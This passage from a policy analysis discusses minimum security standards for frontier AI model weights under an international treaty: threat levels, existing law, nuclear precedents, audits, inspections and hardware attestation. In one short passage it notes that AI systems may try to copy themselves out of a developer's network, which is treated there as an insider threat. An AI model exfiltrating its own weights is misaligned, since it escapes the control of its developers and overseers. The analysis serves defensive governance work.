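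Drafters could define the required protection by naming the attackers a holder must be able to stop or by listing the measures it must take. A requirement to stop crime syndicates stays valid when they change their methods, but nobody can directly observe whether a holder meets it. A list of measures is easier to check, but a holder can complete it and still be easy to rob. The treaty could name the attackers and leave the measures to an annex that technical staff revise.

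The definition of a holder should include any supplier whose staff or software can access the weights. Governments will probably want to exempt their military and intelligence agencies. If they do, an agency with a poorly protected copy could become the weakest link without breaking any rule.

The deadline matters because a weak holder stays weak until it complies. In the earlier five-holder example, four holders each face a 2% yearly risk of theft and the fifth faces 20%. If the fifth takes a full year to reach the others' standard, the chance of at least one theft during that year is 26.2%. The chance falls to 18.3% if it takes six months and to 9.6% if it complies on the first day. A floor could require a holder to disconnect its weights and stop using them until it complies, which would give it a strong reason to hurry.

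A duty to report has to cover suspected thefts as well as proven ones, since a theft may never be proven. It also conflicts with liability, because a party that must pay for a theft has a reason to hide it. The penalty for concealment would therefore have to be larger than the payment for the theft itself. The European Union's code for AI developers usefully states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

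### One level or several

A uniform floor gives every covered model the same protection. It is easy to explain, and no party can argue that its model belongs in a lower class. But a level strict enough for the most dangerous model would be wasteful for a much weaker one, and the cost might keep poorer parties out of the agreement. A floor that rises with capability concentrates spending on the models whose theft would do the most harm. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes tiered standards of this kind against tampering, with one tier for the attackers in RAND's SL4 and a higher one for those in SL5.

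A rising floor is hard to time because a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained the model, and by then the weights exist. Secure buildings and chips take years to plan and produce. If stronger security were required only after a test result, the most dangerous weights would stay under the old level of protection for years, unless the developer had prepared in advance.

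The EU's code asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. A floor could require construction to start a fixed time before the forecast date, though a developer could put off the expense by forecasting a later one.

A pause would make this much easier. If nobody may train a more capable model, the parties can list the models that exist and assign each a security level. They would still have to move a model up if someone found a new use for it or a better way to run it. Two levels may be enough during a pause. Every model above the danger threshold would need protection against criminals and insiders, and models that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research would need protection against states.

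### A standard for criminals and insiders

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is the nearest thing to a ready-made minimum standard. It sets out SL3 as 262 security requirements, or controls, that address 31 attack vectors RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organizations already use. It designed them for holders to adopt step by step within six to twelve months.

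A broader standard already has international approval. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published EN 304 223 in January 2026, with 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to retirement. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, the standard addresses threats such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in a model's inputs. It is a baseline for AI systems in general, so it would be a weak choice for protecting a few exceptionally valuable files.

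SL3 would address a substantial part of the problem, because criminal groups are numerous and both leaks on RAND's list began with someone who had legitimate access. But RAND aimed the controls at organized crime and insiders, and a state that wants frontier weights has far more money, patience and skill. Suppose half of the fifth holder's 20% risk comes from states and SL3 removes the other half completely. The total risk for the five holders would fall from 26.2% to about 17%, and most of the remaining risk would still come from the fifth holder.

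SL3 is a sensible level to require by the first deadline, because a holder that can't stop a disgruntled employee can't stop an intelligence service either. Later deadlines should require more, because states outside the agreement and parties cheating within it have the most to gain from a stolen model.

### The draft standard for the strongest states

Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025. About 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers, work on the group's technical side. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

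The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and skills years ahead of anything public. The draft's defense starts by disconnecting the developer's network from all outside networks. Inside that network, the weights stay in smaller areas called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there.

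A physical limit on the data that can leave an enclave is meant to prevent the theft of weights even if the other defences fail. Thiergart and colleagues give no general figure for this limit. At 250 kilobits per second, for example, moving one terabyte would take about a year, or about six weeks if the thief first compressed the file to an eighth of its size. The same connection could carry roughly 8,000 tokens of text per second, which is enough for a research staff but not for a service with millions of users.

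Other measures deal with people and buildings. The racks need shielding, because electronic equipment gives off signals that a spy can pick up. Nobody may bring a wireless device into areas where staff handle protected information. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and staff face stricter checks as their access increases.

Such a network suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the draft's main case. It fits less well with an agreement like MIRI's, which is meant to let the public keep using existing models. A network with no outside connections cannot serve the public. Parties would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to withdraw from public use, and protect the rest at a lower security level.

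The draft is also incomplete. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves many ordinary controls to later versions. It treats AI systems that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat but has no measures specifically for them. This looks like a serious omission after the intrusion at Hugging Face, although isolation would also help against such systems.

### Whether any holder can keep out a top state

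The case for trying is that the defences are independent. A state that bribes an employee still has to get past a second person, and one that breaks into a computer still has to move a terabyte of data through a narrow connection. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in the United States. The proposal assumes that money and government help can close most of the gap.

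Sceptics also have good arguments. Weights can stay encrypted in storage, but running a model requires them in readable form somewhere in the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips don't protect them well enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attacks. It is also uncertain whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two enclaves against a state.

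Existing data-centre standards have other gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious system, because lost computing time is expensive.

The supply chain is an even harder problem for an international agreement. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that AI data centres depend on some components made in China and recommends moving production to more trusted places. But a treaty between the United States and China can't list either country's factories as trusted for both. Each party would have to choose suppliers it trusted, and the other would have to accept that choice.

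Another objection is that nobody will really adopt the measures. Isolation slows research, and a company under pressure may install a cheaper substitute and describe it as equivalent. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) first identify the losses an AI data centre must prevent, then weigh protection against needs such as connectivity and human presence, instead of starting with a list of threats and technical controls. This approach could expose a bad compromise early, but companies would still be under pressure to make one.

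Whether SL5 is "achievable" depends on how long it has to work. RAND's definition doesn't include a success rate, so suppose a holder at SL5 has a 90% chance of keeping its weights through a two-year operation by a top state. A single holder under constant attack would then have a 59% chance of keeping its weights for ten years. If the state attacked five holders at once, there would be a 7% chance that all five kept their weights over the same ten years. Even very good security may only delay a theft if the pause is long and many holders have copies, though a delay is still valuable if the pause is meant to buy time.

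### What current law requires

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations began in August 2025 and the European Commission's enforcement powers a year later.

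The Code's security provisions contain several parts of a common minimum. Developers must protect a model against unauthorized release, access and theft throughout its life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, and ALLAI (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on that goal. The goal must cover insiders and non-state attackers, but signatories have considerable discretion over whether to include states. The Code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download. It also sets a five-day deadline for an initial report of a serious breach, such as the theft of weights.

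Coverage is less settled. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the most capable class. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. The Code also lets small companies comply in simpler ways. That is reasonable for most regulation, but a small company with a very capable model could be the weak link that a common minimum is meant to remove.

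Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that little of the AI Act addresses malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires extensive cybersecurity measures. They worry that companies have too much discretion under such codes and that regulators lack the staff to oversee them. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it provides no model for how a treaty could cover the holders of those systems.

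In the United States, federal policy is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports that officials will work out the safeguards for weights during implementation. Those safeguards protect developers who take part and could matter a great deal if an agency received a copy of the weights, but they would not make a developer protect its own copies any better.

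NIST is working on technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which the government's AI Action Plan calls for. It announced a July 2026 workshop on the subject, with RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft on the agenda for the same session (NIST, 2026). A few days later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft study of threats and security gaps for NIST. None of this obliges a company to do anything, though it may produce text that a later law adopts.

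State laws go further, but mostly by requiring transparency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. It treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A treaty could not use that definition, because the parties would need to know about a theft long before anyone was hurt.

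New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds safety and incident-reporting duties backed by civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would also require outside audits but would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

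Congress may yet create a national duty. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluations and reports of major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The bill would apply only to the largest developers, so a cloud host or a state agency with a copy could fall outside it. Democrats won both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of new AI policy was still unclear.

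China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their systems under a graded scheme, with stricter duties where an attack would do more damage. The law could apply to an AI developer's network, but it isn't specific to frontier weights. According to *Tech Extra*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's leading models. Such limits might stop some companies from publishing weights. Those companies would then have more private weights to protect, but the limits alone would not make them protect those weights well.

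Two agreements from September 2026 come closer to the subject, but neither sets a minimum standard of security. Six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. An auditor could examine weight security under the accord, but it has no legal force. The United States and China also agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could use the channel to report a theft of weights, but the agreement doesn't specify how well holders must protect them.

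### Proposals for a treaty

The same month, 22 leaders signed a call for common standards, independent testing and shared reports of serious incidents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that neither the United States nor China signed, although most frontier developers are in those two countries. Singapore then proposed a United Nations convention on AI safeguards, and the General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December. Singapore looks to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for verification.

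*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a more specific proposal for a treaty with security audits. The treaty would be "conditional", meaning that developers could train models above a compute threshold only with rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its management. National AI safety institutes would be in charge of the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

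Putting security in the same process as safety would let the institutes fail a developer that had a well-behaved model but poor security, and stop its work until its security improved. The threat of a pause would also deter a company in a race more than a small fine would.

But the treaty's main sanction stops future training and leaves existing weights where they are. During a general pause it would have even less effect, since nobody would be training frontier models anyway. The institutes would need further power to make a holder disconnect, move or delete its weights. They would also have to agree on what a passing audit meant. The review notes that even tests of models, which have had far more attention, cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

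### How the nuclear floor took shape

The closest precedent for a security floor in a treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. It divides material into three categories by type and quantity, with two kilograms of plutonium being enough for the highest category. During storage as part of international transport, material in that category must be in a guarded area that only people of proven trustworthiness may enter.

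Those rules were fairly precise but covered only international transport. Governments regarded protection at home as their own business, so a state could meet the Convention's transport rules and still keep plutonium in a badly guarded domestic store.

In July 2005, the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an amendment that extended the treaty to domestic use, storage and transport, and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The amendment could not take effect until two-thirds of the parties had ratified it, which took until May 2016. If an AI agreement took as long to amend, a minimum security standard that the parties agreed to revise in 2027 would not change until 2038.

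The amendment gained breadth by giving up precision. It contains twelve principles, such as defence in depth and a graded approach, which parties must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Each state bases its protection on its own assessment of the threat, much as each signatory to the EU's code chooses its own Security Goal. The IAEA publishes much more detailed recommendations, but the treaty doesn't make them binding. The amended Convention also excludes material for military purposes.

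A vague minimum standard can still be useful. The nuclear Convention obliges parties to make theft a crime and to help each other recover stolen material, and it gave them a shared vocabulary for protection. Help with recovery is much less useful for model weights, so an AI agreement would have to rely more on prevention, which the Convention defines least precisely.

Treaties can move faster, as one did in shipping. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments added a security code for ships and ports to the main convention on safety at sea, adopting it in December 2002 and bringing it into effect in July 2004. Under that convention, a technical change enters into force on a set date unless enough parties object, so it doesn't have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve it. An AI agreement could use the same procedure for its annex of security measures.

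### Whether a floor sinks to the weakest party

If every party must agree to the floor, the one with the worst security has an incentive to bargain it down. The nuclear amendment's flexible wording is the kind that many governments will accept. The five-holder example helps show when a low floor is harmful. In that example, a strict floor means a 1% yearly risk and a mild one means 5%.

| Outcome | Risk at each strong holder | Risk at the fifth holder | Chance of at least one theft per year |
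|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2% | 20% | 26.2% |
| Strict floor, but the fifth holder refuses it | 1% | 20% | 23.2% |
| Mild floor, and strong holders keep their standards | 2% | 5% | 12.4% |
| Mild floor, and strong holders drop to it | 5% | 5% | 22.6% |
| Strict floor that everyone meets | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |

A lenient minimum that the fifth holder accepts reduces the risk much more than a strict one that it refuses, so accepting a weaker minimum to win its agreement may be a good trade. The benefit almost disappears if the strong holders cut their own security spending to match the minimum.

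The agreement could prevent this by forbidding holders to reduce their current protection. It could also set a low floor for the first year and schedule later increases in the text, so that a reluctant party would have to accept the whole schedule when it joined. These rules don't help if the fifth holder's government will accept only a floor that changes nothing. The others would then need to offer help or stop that holder from keeping the weights.

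### A pledge not to steal

If the likely thief is a state, the parties could promise not to steal from each other. This would not require shielded buildings, and governments could sign the pledge in a day.

The best-known example had mixed results. In September 2015, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said China had broken its promise.

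The wording also covered only theft for commercial advantage and left out espionage for national security, which both countries continued to practise. A government that stole frontier weights could easily say it had done so for its own defence. A pledge in an AI agreement would have to ban taking weights for any purpose, and intelligence services would be reluctant to give up such a valuable target.

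Even a sincere pledge would bind only the parties. Suppose that other parties' spies account for half of each holder's risk in the example, and that a pledge halves that part. The total yearly risk would fall from 26.2% to 20%. Bringing the fifth holder up to the others' standard without a pledge would lower it to 9.6%, and doing both would lower it to 7.3%.

Threats of punishment could supplement the promise. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important of all the areas they considered. For deterrence to work, the thief must expect to lose more than it gains. If V is the value of the weights to the thief, s the chance that the theft succeeds and a the chance that the victim identifies the thief, then the punishment must cost the thief more than:

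sV / a

If a theft has a 20% chance of success and the victim identifies one thief in ten, deterring it requires a punishment twice as large as the value of the weights. During a pause, when stolen weights keep their value for years, that could be more than any government would be willing to impose. If better security reduces the chance of success to 2%, the necessary punishment falls to a fifth of the weights' value. Better monitoring would reduce it further by making thieves easier to identify. A pledge backed by threats can therefore rely on small punishments only where the weights are already well protected, and it would not stop a criminal or an insider whom nobody could trace.

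## Checking a rival's security without weakening it

Parties can rely on a security floor only if they can tell whether the others meet it. The United States would want to know how well Chinese developers protect their model weights, and China would want to know the same about American developers. But a detailed account of a company's defences also shows a thief where to attack. The governments with the strongest reasons to inspect a rival's frontier developers also have the best spies and the most use for the weights.

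### How proof can help a thief

Arms control has long had the same problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements because it has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their argument to AI and recalls the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

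Inspecting the security of model weights is harder in one way than inspecting weapons such as missiles, which an inspector can't carry away. An inspector who learns how a company guards its weights has learned part of how to steal them. The company can make some of this knowledge out of date by changing its passwords and encryption keys after the visit, but it can't quickly change its building, its suppliers or the people who have access.

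Daley describes a cycle that starts when a party that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other party is then less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access. Those demands make the first party more afraid of spying. AI can speed up the cycle by extracting secrets from records that look harmless. A series of reports on chip use, for example, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A party also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same records years later with better tools.

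The cycle does not always prevent agreement. Vaynman argues in a book that political uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

Some leakage may be worth accepting. In the earlier five-holder example, inspections that brought the fifth holder to the others' 2% and leaked nothing would cut the total yearly risk from 26.2% to 9.6%. If leaks then doubled the risk at all five holders to 4%, the total would be 18.5%, still below the original 26.2%. The benefit would disappear only if leaks raised every holder's risk to about 5.9%. But a strong holder whose own risk doubled would have good reason to object, even though the group was safer.

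### Declarations and domestic auditors

The least intrusive option is for each party to declare that its holders meet the floor. This reveals almost nothing to a thief, but it proves very little, because the other parties must trust a government that would rather not admit a failure. A declaration that lists every copy of the weights is more useful, because a later theft from an unlisted copy would expose it as false. To keep the list from thieves, a party could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. The party could show the list itself after an incident.

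An auditor from the holder's own country can see much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The audits would cover protection against model theft, among other things. AALs describe how much confidence an audit gives, while RAND's security levels describe which attackers a holder can stop. A very thorough audit could therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that a holder had reached only SL2, so a treaty would have to specify both the security and the confidence it required.

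| Level | Duration and access | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | When it might be ready, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks, with network access to one system and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already available |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
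| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any process | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

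Brundage and colleagues say the dates for the two highest levels are uncertain and assume that large investments begin soon. AAL-2 would catch carelessness, but its auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A domestic regulator may accept that assumption, but a rival government would worry that the company, its auditor and their government were deceiving it together.

Brundage and colleagues call the confidence that AAL-4 offers "treaty-grade", and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify cooperation on AI safety and security. But they judge AAL-4 infeasible today. An AAL-4 audit needs hardware and logs that can expose tampering by a government, and auditors whom both sides accept. These requirements are a bigger obstacle than money, since even several million dollars a year is small beside the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

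Auditors can also examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave its weight storage exposed, or may have placed a customized model in a customer's data centre. An audit of a security floor therefore has to begin by finding every copy of the model weights. Auditors are also a security risk themselves, because deep access can expose weights to theft, and an auditor that works for several companies may carry secrets between them.

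### Inspectors from other countries

MIRI's draft treaty uses foreign inspectors in two ways. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the site of any training run that needs approval, and either side could withhold its consent. A party that suspected a violation could also ask for a challenge inspection, to which Scher and colleagues attach several conditions:

- The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus.
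- The inspected party must grant access within 24 hours.
- The inspected party and the party that asked must both approve the inspectors.
- A party need not accept more than 20 inspections a year.

The consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also ties challenge inspections to evidence of dangerous AI activities, which it defines in terms of creating superintelligence. Parties would therefore have to add poor protection of weights as grounds for inspection.

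A day's notice matters more when inspecting security than when inspecting chips. A large cluster is hard to move in 24 hours while the other side watches the exits, but staff can switch an alarm back on or hide a portable drive in that time. A short-notice inspection therefore shows how well a holder protects its weights that day, and inspectors would need logs from earlier months to learn how well it usually protects them.

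Inspectors from a rival state have a strong incentive to look carefully, so a favorable report from them would be convincing. Their inspections would also require the most trust from the inspected party. MIRI's draft bars inspectors at training sites from taking away data or storage devices and limits challenge inspectors' reports to what is relevant to the agreement, but inspectors could still remember security details such as where the guards stand.

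Inspectors from a third country would be less tied to either side, but they may still want the weights, especially if their state has plenty of chips but no frontier model. Mixed teams could reduce this risk because the inspectors would watch each other. However, each added government would also learn about the holder's defences.

For sensitive sites such as military data centres, MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments would probably insist on this. This arrangement would also leave parties knowing least about the copies that have no public record.

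### Attacks that reveal only the result

Parties could learn more by paying specialists to try to steal the weights. A successful attempt proves that the holder cannot stop that kind of attack. A full report of how the testers got in would help thieves, so only the holder would receive it. The other parties would learn only whether the holder had passed. Daley proposes a similar arrangement for testing treaty monitoring systems. A panel that all the parties trust would protect its methods and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. He acknowledges that this does not work if the parties distrust the panel.

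Passing such a test proves less than failing it. Suppose each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If that chance were 20%, 14 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so they would be fairly good evidence that the true chance was lower. To show with the same confidence that the chance was below 2%, the testers would have to fail 149 times in a row. They also can't imitate the strongest attackers, who could have up to $1 billion to spend under the draft SL5 standard. Simulated attacks are therefore good for finding very weak holders, which is the most important task for an agreement, but they can't certify that a holder's security is very strong.

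If testers announced that a named holder had failed, thieves would know where to go, even if the announcement gave no details. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before an auditor publishes its results. Testers under a treaty could likewise give a holder a deadline for repairs, and name it to the other parties only if it missed that deadline.

### Hardware that controls where weights open

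A holder could also encrypt its weights so that only approved machines can open them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an early version of such a system, which the company OPAQUE calls the Weight Custody Manifest. It uses attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself and the software it is running. The exchange has four steps:

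1. A server that needs the weights asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
2. The server's chips sign a reply that ties the challenge to the software on that server.
3. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and recent, and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them.
4. If the server meets the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only the approved software on that server can use. Otherwise it sends nothing.

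Inspectors could examine the broker's records without seeing the weights or the building. The records would show which machines had opened the weights and with what software. They would not show whether the holder vets its staff or whether an unencrypted copy remains in an old backup. The broker can also refuse further keys to a holder that no longer meets the conditions. This would give an agreement a way to enforce its security floor, though not against anyone who had already copied the decrypted weights.

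The public version is still far from reliable enough for a treaty. Its 91 tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but that is the company's own account. A more basic problem is that an attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can forge signatures that are indistinguishable from real ones. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this type, and a government that controls the data centre has as much time as it needs to attempt one.

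*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise warns that existing AI chips may not withstand well-resourced states. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked the protection of weights inside chips fourth in importance among the areas they considered, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Both are still future projects.

Attestation replaces trust in inspectors with trust in the chip's designer and whoever runs the broker. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies, so China would have reason to doubt their signatures, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's. The broker would also be a valuable target, because a thief who already had the encrypted file could get the model by stealing the key from the broker.

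### When the treaty body holds the weights

Verification can also create new copies of model weights. Under MIRI's draft, the Coalition Technical Body may ask for checkpoints from any training run that needs approval, including the finished model. The rule would cover an existing frontier model only if someone trained it further. The draft counts fine-tuning as training, so a developer that used more than 10^22 FLOP to adapt such a model might have to hand over the result. The technical body would then hold frontier weights, perhaps from several developers. Models that parties train from scratch under the limit could also become more dangerous as methods improve.

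The article on training protects these copies only by saying that the technical body "will maintain robust security practices". Another article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this could include the checkpoints and anything inspectors had learned about a holder's defences. The rule is meant to let each government reach its own conclusions about compliance, but it would undo much of the confidentiality the draft promises elsewhere.

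Suppose inspections have brought all five holders to a 2% risk, and the treaty body then receives a copy of their models.

| Yearly risk of theft at the treaty body | Chance of at least one theft from anyone |
|---|---|
| No copy | 9.6% |
| 2% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 18.4% | 26.2%, the same as before the inspections |

A treaty body would add little risk if it were as secure as the model holders, but poor security there could undo everything the inspections had achieved. A single theft from the body could also expose every party's model at once.

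Other verification tools have the same problem. Rerunning declared work to check it requires a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". If the work used frontier weights, that data centre would need a copy of them too. Monitoring equipment poses a smaller but more common risk. MIRI's draft would allow cameras and network sensors at monitored sites, so a holder trying to keep unknown devices away from its weights would have to let some in.

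Testing models where they already are would avoid most of the extra copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines more than 20 verification mechanisms, treats the confidentiality of company and state secrets as a design requirement. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side of a model test keep its material private, though so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use. Until such methods work on frontier models, an agreement could require the treaty body to test at the developer's site, and to meet the same minimum security standard as everyone else if it ever keeps a copy of a model.

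### How the IAEA reviews nuclear security

The IAEA already sends foreign experts to examine how countries guard dangerous material. It set up its International Physical Protection Advisory Service in 1995, and the first teams went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) reports that the service completed its hundredth mission in 2023, in Zambia, and that more than 60 countries have hosted one. The host country chooses which of five subjects, including computer security, the team reviews. The United States has hosted a team at a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, so even a nuclear-armed state will admit foreign experts to some sensitive sites.

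The missions are voluntary and confidential, though news reports may describe who went and what they looked at. NEI Magazine's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*, for example, names the experts' eight home countries and a power station and a fuel plant that they visited. The IAEA also lets countries learn from one another's strengths without publishing anyone's weaknesses. With the hosts' permission, it collects good practices from the missions in a database, which holds more than 500 of them and is open only to contacts that governments have designated. It has published 100 of these practices in *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*.

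The IAEA has accepted the same scrutiny itself. According to its *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, experts have reviewed the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. An AI treaty body that held model weights could accept similar reviews.

But the IAEA designed the missions to give advice, and they don't prove anything to a rival. A country with poor security can decline to invite a team or ignore its recommendations. Only 22 of the first 96 reviews were follow-ups. The IAEA also holds that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The missions do show that governments will let foreigners examine their security when the host controls the invitation and the report. An AI agreement could begin the same way and later make the visits compulsory. The other parties would then learn only whether the host had carried out the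 recommendations by a set date.

### Whether strong security hides cheating

Good security also obstructs spying meant to verify compliance. A government that suspects a rival of secret training may intercept messages, recruit an employee or break into a network, and a thief would use the same methods to steal the weights. MIRI's draft explicitly allows parties to use cyber operations to verify compliance. It forbids parties from interfering with such verification when it is consistent with international law, and from hindering it through deliberate concealment. A rival could accuse a holder of concealment for isolating its network and shielding its racks, even if the holder did so to meet a strict security floor. A spy caught inside the network could claim to have been checking for violations.

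Inspection need not conflict much with security, because inspectors rarely need to see what a thief would want to steal. To find forbidden training, they mainly need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. They can count chips and measure power and network traffic without copying any weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Strong security can also help inspectors, since weights that can't leave a data centre are easier to monitor.

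A party that wanted to cheat would protect its secret site as well as it could, whether or not the agreement had a security floor. Complying with the floor might still help it cheat, by training its staff and giving it an innocent reason to buy shielded equipment. Drafters could reduce the conflict by stating that protecting declared weights does not count as concealment if inspectors have another agreed way to check the site, and that the right to verify never includes a right to copy weights.

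Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a different reason for leaving rivals some access. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that states can deter one another from racing to dominance if each knows its rivals could sabotage the attempt, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It requires every major project to remain vulnerable to sabotage, so a project that no rival could observe or damage would be destabilizing. They also want to keep dangerous weights away from terrorists, so holders still need good security against weaker attackers.

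In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher consider a future based on threats of sabotage but prefer a coordinated halt. A government relying on sabotage would have to judge when a rival was close enough to dominance to justify an attack, and a mistake in either direction could be disastrous. The attack might also only delay the project. Sabotage could also undermine an agreement that depends on secure weights, because a spy who can corrupt a training run from inside the network may also be able to copy the model. States outside the agreement could use the same opening.

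However, states can disrupt a rival's data centre even if its computer security is strong. Other states may still be able to find a data centre with an isolated network and cut off its power. MIRI's draft gathers chips into declared sites partly because such sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. Parties could therefore protect weights as strictly as they liked and still be able to stop a rival's training run, although destroying a data centre would not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

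## Helping weaker parties to secure their weights

When an inspection finds that a holder's weights are poorly secured, the holder's government may lack the money, equipment or expertise to fix the problem. The other parties may do better to supply these than to wait for the government to manage alone. Rival states have helped each other protect nuclear weapons and materials in this way before.

### Why a strong party might pay

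Suppose a theft anywhere would cost a strong party $10 billion. In the earlier five-holder example, that party would save about $75 million a year in expected losses by halving its own 2% risk, and about $1.7 billion a year by bringing the fifth holder's risk down to 2%. It should therefore be willing to spend 22 times as much on the fifth holder's security as on halving its own risk, even if the fifth holder belongs to a rival.

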